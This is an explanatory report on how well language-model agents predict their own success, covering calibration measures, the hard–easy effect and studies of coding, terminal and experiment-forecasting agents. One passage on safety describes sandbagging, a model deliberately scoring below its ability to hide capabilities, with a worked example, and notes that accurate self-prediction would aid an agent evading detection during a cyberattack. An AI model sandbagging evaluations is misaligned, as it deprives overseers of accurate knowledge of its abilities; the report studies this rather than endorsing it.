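# Overconfidence in language model agents: what they expect, what they achieve and how it affects their choices

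## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence means expecting better results than one achieves. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Researchers now also look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially in agents. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools or making moves, to reach a goal. A coding agent, for example, receives a bug report, reads and edits the files, runs commands and stops when it has a fix to submit. People who delegate such work want to know beforehand which jobs will succeed, and an obvious way to find out is to ask the agent. In most published tests, agents expect better results than they get, though some models from late 2026 underestimate how well they will do.

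A wrong expectation can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot that answers a single question. An agent repeatedly decides whether to act, consult a tool or ask for help, and one misjudged decision can spoil the steps that follow (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*).

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to find out what an agent expects is to ask it for its probability of success, which is called its stated confidence. A researcher can ask before the work begins (an advance estimate) or after the agent has finished but before the result is known (an after-the-fact estimate). Both estimates refer to the outcome of the whole job. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts predicting success on a job with the older question of whether a model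 knows a fact, such as the capital of France. An agent that predicts whether it can repair a bug has to allow for a series of edits, commands and test runs, any of which may go wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares the percentage a model states with two other signals of confidence, the probability it assigns to the letter of its answer and the share of ten sampled answers that agree. A long software repair has no obvious equivalent of a letter's probability, so the natural method with agents is to ask for a number.

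Asking a model how confident it is has a weakness, because the model might say "80%" while something quite different determines what it does next. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) lists this among the limitations of its experiments. Research on when models decline to answer is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a link between confidence and abstention, while *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly fail to turn their stated confidence into a good policy for abstaining. The measures below assess only whether a stated number is accurate, not whether it reflects a belief that guides action.

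### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfident" covers several different errors. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the psychological literature into three.

Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is. A student who believes she got five of ten quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others, as when the student guesses that she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief or estimate is accurate. For example, people might estimate the length of the Nile by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges typically contain the answer less than half the time.

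These errors can occur separately. A student who is certain that she failed an exam, and then passes, has underestimated herself and been overprecise about it. But when someone gives a single probability for a single item, researchers cannot tell overestimation from overprecision. If someone puts 95% on having answered a question correctly, and is wrong too often at that level, she is both overestimating her performance and too sure of her answers. About 74% of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted had this flaw. The same problem arises when an agent gives one bug repair a 90% chance of success.

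Separating overestimation from overprecision requires a forecast over a set of tasks. In their own experiment, Moore and Healy asked 82 students to assign a probability to each of the eleven possible scores on a ten-question quiz. Comparing the average of a student's forecast with their real score measures overestimation, and the width of the forecast shows how precise the student claims to be. The ranges to which students gave about 90% probability contained the true score 73% of the time. An agent could similarly be asked how likely it is to fix each possible number of bugs out of twenty. When an experiment records only one probability per task, "overconfidence" means overestimation combined with an unknown amount of overprecision. Overplacement applies only when there is someone to compare the agent with, such as an opponent in a game.

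### Four measures

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. For task i, it states a probability of success pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The overconfidence gap is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate:

Gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Researchers usually give the gap between average confidence and the success rate in percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on several sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine points. Because the gap compares only averages, opposite errors cancel. An agent that gives itself a 100% chance on five tasks it fails and a 0% chance on five tasks it solves has a gap of zero.

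The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error on each task before averaging:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A useful landmark is 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is about calibration in the strict sense: agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that things given 70% happen 70% of the time. One sorts the forecasts into bands, say 50–59%, 60–69% and so on, and compares the average forecast in each band with the success rate there. If band k holds nₖ tasks, with average forecast p̄ₖ and success rate ȳₖ, then

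ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether an agent was overconfident or underconfident, and Michael and colleagues therefore report the gap as well. ECE also depends on where the bands begin and end. A low ECE doesn't mean that an agent is competent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly but has a calibration error of zero because it assigns 0% confidence to each answer.

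The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Pair every success with every failure. With S successes and F failures there are S × F pairs. Let W be the number of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, and T the number of ties. Then

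AUROC = (W + ½T) / (S × F)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their sizes.

Calibration and discrimination can fail separately. Grimbly's example is a model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence in every one. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

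### Two agents compared

Two agents might each attempt ten tasks and solve four. Agent A gives all ten tasks an 80% chance of success. Agent B gives 90% to the four it solves and 70% to the six it fails. The lower rows of the table show the results after a correction that replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed among the tasks given that probability.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
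|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 40 points | 38 points |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.298 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score after correction | 0.24 | 0 |
| ECE after correction | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC after correction | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A's average forecast is 80% and its success rate is 40%. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.40. All the forecasts fall in one band, where the average forecast is 0.40 above the success rate. All 24 pairs of a success with a failure are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

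For B the average forecast is 78%, and the Brier score is (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.298. The 90% band is off by 0.10, because the agent solved every task in it, and the 70% band is off by 0.70, because it solved none. Weighting these errors by the number of tasks gives an ECE of 0.04 + 0.42 = 0.46. The error in the 90% band is underconfidence, which reduces the gap (0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38) but increases ECE, so B does worse than A on ECE and better on the gap. With a single band from 50% to 100%, B's ECE would have been 0.38, and B would have done better than A on ECE too.

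B is still the more useful agent. Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure costs a dollar. Either agent loses two dollars if it attempts all ten tasks. If B accepts only the tasks it rates above 80%, it attempts just the four it will complete and earns four dollars. A's ten forecasts are identical, so no cutoff can separate its successes from its failures, and the best option is to decline every task and break even. But a user has to know to set B's cutoff at 80%. One who took B's forecasts at face value would consider 70% good odds, attempt all ten tasks and lose two dollars, as with A. To benefit from B's forecasts, the user needs a record of earlier tasks that shows how often B succeeds at each level of confidence.

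Such a record can improve calibration, as the corrected rows show, but it cannot improve discrimination. Grimbly notes that any correction that keeps forecasts in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. This matters when judging remedies because, as Kaddour and colleagues observe, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration when success is rare, without adding any information about which tasks will fail.

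A case from research mathematics resembles agent B, though with a weaker ordering. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that already had a solution or lacked a usable statement, which left 87. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. ECE was 0.513, almost equal to the gap, because the model was overconfident in every band. AUROC was still 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest-rated conjectures. The AUROC is a rough estimate because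 there were only nine successes, some of them on related problems, but the miscalibration is far too large to be explained by the sample size.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In Moore and Healy's experiment, students scored 8.86 out of 10 on easy quizzes and afterwards estimated 8.64. On hard quizzes they scored 0.71 and estimated 1.50. Their estimates on medium quizzes were almost exactly right. Overplacement showed the opposite pattern, with students ranking themselves too high relative to others on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. The hard–easy effect also appears when people forecast their success at future tasks. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants underrated their chances on an easy first level, which 87% of them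 passed, and overrated their chances on two harder levels.

None of this requires vanity. Moore and Healy explain it as the ordinary result of combining a prior expectation with imperfect information. Before the quiz a student expects some score m. Taking it gives her a rough impression y of how she did. Because the impression is unreliable, her best estimate lies between the two:

Estimated score = w × m + (1 − w) × y

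The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. With m = 5 and w = 0.2, a student whose impressions are right on average will estimate 1.8 after a hard quiz on which she scored 1, and 8.2 after an easy one on which she scored 9. She overestimates the low score and underestimates the high one, even though her reasoning is sensible. The limits of the probability scale have a similar effect, because an agent that fails every task can err only by overestimating its chance of success, and one that always succeeds can err only by underestimating it.

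The choice of tasks can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident, which is an objection to much of the evidence on language models. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, stop being useful once models solve everything in them, so their makers look for tasks that models fail. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and solves 70. Someone then builds a benchmark from the 30 failures and ten of the successes. On those 40 tasks the agent still states 70%, but its success rate is 25%, so it appears overconfident by 45 percentage points. Psychologists had a similar dispute over trivia questions, and some proposed drawing items at random from a familiar class to solve the problem.

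*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions, filtered out those that existing models could answer, and it describes the resulting low scores as "partially by design". Models are also poorly calibrated on it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports calibration errors above 70% for most models. Selecting questions that models fail would produce some of that error even in models with no general bias, so the gap between confidence and accuracy on such a test does not show that models overrate themselves in general. The error still matters, because users who ask questions this difficult will get wrong answers stated with high confidence.

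The 87 conjectures were also selected by failure, since human mathematicians had failed to settle them. But this selection is less of a problem here, because the model knew it was looking for open problems and chose these as ones it had a fair chance of settling.

Answering the objection requires easy tasks. An agent with a general upward bias should still be overconfident on them, except at the very top of the scale, while an agent whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty should be underconfident. Several levels of difficulty are better still, because they show how fast confidence falls as success does. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to test this. A model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and a minimum age, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability, so the difficulty is known.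 The models were overconfident at one year, where they stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%, and underconfident at 20 years, where they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. The gap would be zero at a success rate of about 66% if it followed a straight line between those two points. This pattern was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than in ordinary chat models.

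Other tests that vary the difficulty show a change in the same direction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on standard and hard tasks. When success estimates came from the models' ratings of effort, the signed gap was higher on the hard tasks for all twelve. It rose from 1.5 to 25.7 points for the GPT model and from −16.9 to −6.0 for Claude, so a model can show the hard–easy pattern while being underconfident on both sets of tasks. Training for calibration does not remove the pattern by itself. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained this way was underconfident on an easier mathematics set and 23 points overconfident on a harder one. These tests mostly use questions with short answers, so extending the result to long agent tasks is an assumption until someone varies the difficulty of those too.

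Discrimination scores help because a uniform excess of confidence does not affect them. If an agent has a large gap and an AUROC near 0.5, its forecasts carry almost no information about which of the tested tasks it will solve, however hard the benchmark is on average. But AUROC also depends on difficulty. On one set of exam questions, Grimbly found an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. Almost all of this difference disappeared when only the hardest English questions were kept, so that accuracy was equally low in both groups, because confidence ranked those English answers poorly too. The difference therefore seems to reflect difficulty more than a weakness in how models judge themselves outside English. Two agents' discrimination scores are comparable only on tasks of similar difficulty.

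## Predictions made before the work starts

To get an advance estimate, a researcher has to ask for it separately from the attempt, so that the model doesn't start the task first. In their prompt for programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues told the model not to solve the problem yet, warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for the chance of getting it right in a single attempt, stated only as a percentage. They wanted careful estimates, but did not tell the models to avoid overconfidence.

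Reasoning models complicate this because they work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. On a short programming task, the model could write and check the whole program there, then report its confidence in a finished solution instead of making a prediction. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero on short tasks. This means they measured snap judgements, which they list as a significant limitation. Long tasks don't have this problem, since an agent cannot open files or run commands in its hidden text.

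Before today's agents existed, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The models predicted this well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds.

### Short programming tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

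More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by average score on four standard benchmarks and found no trend in the Llama or GPT families. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The rise in AUROC is more informative, because overconfidence also falls when a model solves more tasks without changing its forecasts. But Claude's AUROC started low, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

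A model can do better than chance at predicting which tasks it will solve without knowing much about itself. Of the 1,140 tasks in the original comparison, 271 were solved by every model and 193 by none, so the choice of model made no difference on about two-fifths of them. A forecaster that could recognise a hard programming task but knew nothing about its own abilities would therefore do fairly well. Kadavath and colleagues had raised the same worry about their own results. They compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which indicates some self-knowledge but not a great deal.

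The accuracy of advance estimates also matters for safety. An agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection if it fails, so one that can accurately predict which attacks will fail is more dangerous. Accurate estimates would also help a model sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability on a test to hide what it can do. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, but expects to solve 80 and wants to score 40, so it spoils half of its answers and scores 30. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would undershoot their targets like this, by enough that testers would probably notice.

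### Longer jobs at the command line

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) put the same question to agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The tasks include configuring systems, repairing code and processing data. They compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which have 9 billion each and are small enough to run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work.

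Suvarna and colleagues showed each model only the task description and asked for the probability that it would succeed. They asked five times per task and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. They then ran up to 32 attempts at each task, so they could compare the forecast with a measured success rate instead of a single pass or fail. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. The forecasts below are each model's success rate plus the reported gap.

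| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: average forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: gap | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: average forecast | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: gap | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 has the smallest gap between forecast and success rate, even though its forecasts are the highest on both benchmarks, because it also succeeds most often. On TBLite, the three models' forecasts differ by only nine points, while their success rates differ by 31. The extra training that turned Qwen3.5-9B into Tmax-9B also narrowed the gap on TBLite mostly by raising the success rate, which rose by 13 points while the average forecast fell by about three.

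Models with very different abilities can make the same forecast. On a token authentication task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B was more realistic on another task, where it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts.

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark by almost as much as their success rates fell. The gap between forecast and success rate therefore widened, as the hard–easy effect predicts, but only by two or three points. GLM-5.2 was also overconfident on TBLite, where it succeeded nearly three-quarters of the time. A general upward bias would explain that better than a weak response to difficulty. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Suvarna and colleagues counted attempts that ended in an error as failures.

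Alternatively, the models may have been estimating whether they could solve a task at all, rather than whether their next attempt would succeed. Given 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 solved 92% of the TBLite tasks at least once, Tmax-9B 84% and Qwen3.5-9B 85%. The two small models' average forecasts are much closer to these figures than to their single-attempt success rates. This could be a coincidence, and this explanation cannot account for the 88% forecast on a task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved. But the distinction matters to anyone who delegates a job, because an agent that can do a task may still fail on its first attempt.

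The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Only GLM-5.2 beat the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. Even so, it would have done slightly better by giving its average success rate, 73%, for every task:

0.73 × (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.20

Correcting the average bias would not help much. Subtracting it from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of the bias, ignoring the few forecasts that would drop below zero. That gives about 0.19 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.26 for Qwen3.5-9B. Always forecasting each model's average success rate would give 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. The corrected forecasts therefore do about as well as forecasting the same number for every task, and would do little to help a user decide which jobs to hand over.

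Models are also optimistic before starting tasks outside software. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, and found that they generally expected near-complete success before they began. They lowered their expectations as they worked, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw several models become more confident during long software repairs. More information also does not reliably help models distinguish successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made in advance tended to do this better than estimates made in an ordinary review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant.

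### Predicting the results of experiments

Agents increasingly run machine-learning experiments, in which they change a program, train it and see whether its score improves. Training is slow, so agents can come up with ideas faster than they can test them and have to choose which to try. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can judge an idea before anyone tries it.

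Bansal and colleagues took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and started each with a program of middling quality. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) proposed changes and carried them out. For each competition, each model suggested four changes to the starting program and two follow-ups to each result, which made 288 ideas. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. The bad ideas had to be plausible proposals, not sabotage. After the researchers removed failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 ideas remained.

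Five models then predicted the new score, given the current program, its score, the idea and the exact change to the code. These forecasts are about the effect of a change, often one that another model proposed, so they don't measure a model's confidence in itself. But a research agent needs this kind of forecast before it commits hours of computing time.

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Bansal and colleagues measured each change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. They then fitted a straight line:

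Predicted change = a + b × actual change

If b is 1, the predictions grow as fast as the actual changes. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from the published results, by dividing R² by b. It gives the slope of the reverse line, which predicts the actual change from the predicted one.

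| Model | Direction right | R² | Slope b | Actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ |

The models usually predicted correctly whether an idea would help or hurt, but were much worse at predicting by how much. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five underestimate the size of changes, both good and bad. For example, when an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average. The constant a was close to zero for every model, so there was no general bias towards predicting improvements.

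Underestimating large changes is not necessarily a mistake, however, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions, as Moore and Healy's students did. The last column shows how the real differences between ideas compared with the predicted ones. When Opus 5.5 predicted that one idea would do 1σ better than another, the real difference averaged about 0.8σ, and for Kimi K3 it was about 0.6σ. Given how much the models knew, their forecasts were too extreme. Someone planning experiments with Opus 5.5 should expect differences between ideas to be about a fifth smaller than predicted, but the biggest successes to exceed their forecasts.

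Even imperfect forecasts can save a lot of work. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first will, on average, beat the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does. That fraction is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. These figures are averages, and R² varies widely between tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

An agent also makes an implicit forecast when it proposes an idea. When asked for changes that would improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. Some changes meant to lower the score raised it. In a task on identifying dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps a model simple, expecting a worse result. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ. When the models made explicit predictions, however, they did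 not favour their own ideas. They rated their own proposals only 0.01σ higher than the other forecasters did, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The prompt may partly explain why there is no general optimism here, even though it appears in nearly every test of stated confidence. The prompt includes a warning that changes sometimes make the score worse and an instruction to predict honestly, "negative outcomes included". Another possible reason is that the models saw finished code, so they didn't have to forecast their own mistakes in writing it.

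The models could also think before answering. More reasoning raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but barely changed it for the two weaker models. The BigCodeBench experiment, which used snap judgements, may therefore understate how well strong models can forecast when they have time to think. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so chance variation in training accounts for some of the error. They also used small problems, and forecasts about large training runs could be more or less accurate.

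### General ability and particular tasks

Although models are overconfident about tasks, *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that recent models underestimate their own capabilities in general. They can identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chat service supplies) they can't identify their version or whether they are a large or small model.

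Variengien asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Like an IQ score, it is meant to capture a broad ability, and a model's score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and Haiku 5.5, from its lowest tier, gave themselves similar scores.

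The models could then search the web and write programs to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. The changes they did make came mostly from finding out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released after that date, not from how well they had just performed. Variengien suggests that models judge their own abilities largely by what their training text says about older, weaker models.

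Variengien notes that these are quick experiments. The measure also has a weakness, because a model needs other models' scores to place itself on the index, and its training data can't include scores published after the data ends. A newly released model may estimate its score too low because its training data doesn't show how far the scale now extends, even if its estimate of its own abilities is fairly accurate.

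Underrating one's general level is compatible with overrating one's chance on a particular task, because the chance also depends on how hard the task is. A simple model from the theory of testing makes this clear:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

Here A is ability and D is difficulty, on the same scale. If both are 5, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If it thinks its ability is 4 and the difficulty is 2.6, it will estimate an 80% chance. It is overconfident by 30 points even though it underrated its ability, because it underrated the difficulty by more. Difficulty is easy to underrate before starting work, because a bug report describes what is wrong but seldom lists the obstacles to fixing it.

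A model might also base its forecast mainly on how difficult the task description looks, and give little weight to its view of its own general ability. The two forecasts for the token-authentication task were both 88%, which would fit this explanation, but one task is weak evidence.

On hard quizzes, Moore and Healy's students also overestimated their scores but underestimated their rank. The index, like rank, compares a model with other models, while an advance estimate, like an estimate of a quiz score, is about an absolute result.

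*MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories and found that they could identify their stronger and weaker subjects better than chance but were still systematically overconfident. They also failed to learn from feedback, much like the models that Variengien let test themselves. However, Barkan and colleagues found that some models, notably Claude Sonnet, became less overconfident after seeing their own failures earlier in a conversation.

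The findings may also differ because they come from different models. The newest models in the BigCodeBench experiment were from 2025, and the terminal study tested one large model and two small ones. Variengien's examples are from late 2026. Overconfidence was already falling across successive Claude models, so the latest ones might now underrate themselves on individual tasks as well. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same models to estimate both their general ability and their chances of success on a set of tasks, then have them do the tasks.

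## Estimates made during and after the work

In most tests, agents are still overconfident after finishing a job, and the information they gained while working helps them less than one would expect to tell good work from bad. This information includes which files they changed, which commands failed and whether their own tests passed.

### Reviewing a finished repair

In the most direct comparison, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to real software projects, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks, and tests determined whether each attempt worked.

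A second agent, running on the same model as the agent doing the work, made the estimates. This estimator could read files and search the code and its history, but could not change or run anything. Before the attempt, it saw the task description and the project's files. Afterwards, it also saw the patch, the finished set of changes. A third version of the estimator, discussed below, had to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. Some of the averages in the table come from adding the reported gap to the success rate.

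| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

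Seeing the patch changed the average estimate by only about three points for GPT and Claude. Gemini's average fell from 99%, which had left almost no room to rate one task above another, but it was still 55 points too high. The best Brier score in the experiment was 0.26, so every set of estimates did worse than answering 50% each time, which would score 0.25.

AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models. This is only weak evidence that seeing the patch makes a model worse at telling its successes from its failures, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's two intervals overlapped just as much. Kaddour and colleagues consider it suggestive that all three models moved in the same direction, but three independent comparisons would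 agree a quarter of the time by chance, and these weren't independent because the models worked on the same tasks. There was no sign of the improvement one would expect from reading the finished code.

One possible reason is that an incorrect patch can look correct. In a task on the web browser qutebrowser, the estimator first gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator raised this to 82%, but the patch failed. The estimator had identified the real difficulty beforehand, and the finished code drew its attention away from it. Overestimates like this were common, with reviewers giving 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success.

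### Confidence during the work

An estimate made partway through a run could save money if it fell when the run was going wrong, because a user could then stop the run or step in. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by showing the estimator the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. They prompted it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.

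| Average estimate | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work and recovered once the patch was complete. The fall did not help identify failures. It occurred in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs than in failed ones, by 46 points against 38. Gemini's estimates separated successes from failures a little better, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second.

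A falling average estimate can look like good calibration as it passes the actual success rate. Claude's average was 10 points too high at the halfway mark and 10 points too low at the next checkpoint, so it must have been about right somewhere in between. But its AUROC was 0.52 at both checkpoints, so its estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

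Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in many models when they asked the working agent itself. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or a piece of Python code. After every call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the problem with the calls it had left. The agent gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told it to try its best, but said they would judge it on the accuracy of its estimates, not on whether the repair succeeded.

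All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on each task, although the researchers had expected the agents' estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was significantly better in the final estimates than in the first for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The Sonnet models improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. But it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended up lower than it started. For several of them, it recovered when they were asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. Reasoning models did no better than the others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training in reasoning to teach models to notice when they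 were going wrong.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. They had no models in common. Kaddour and colleagues used an outside reader, with a prompt that mentioned confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked agents partway through their own work. Those agents also had their own earlier estimates in the conversation, which may have discouraged them from lowering their confidence.

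The timing of the estimates could also explain much of why they fell in one experiment and rose in the other. An agent that has taken 75% of its steps always has an unfinished patch. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls instead, and when an agent finished early they carried its last estimate forward to the 70th call, so their later averages include more and more finished repairs. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 jumped from 17% to 61% once the patch was complete. A model that gives much higher estimates once its work is finished could therefore produce both results. Testing this would require estimates from both the working agent and an outside reader at the same points in the same runs.

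### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues suspected that their reviewers were looking for reasons to approve a patch. For the third set of estimates in the first table, they told the reviewer to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, and to report them before giving a probability. This adversarial review lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for every model. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

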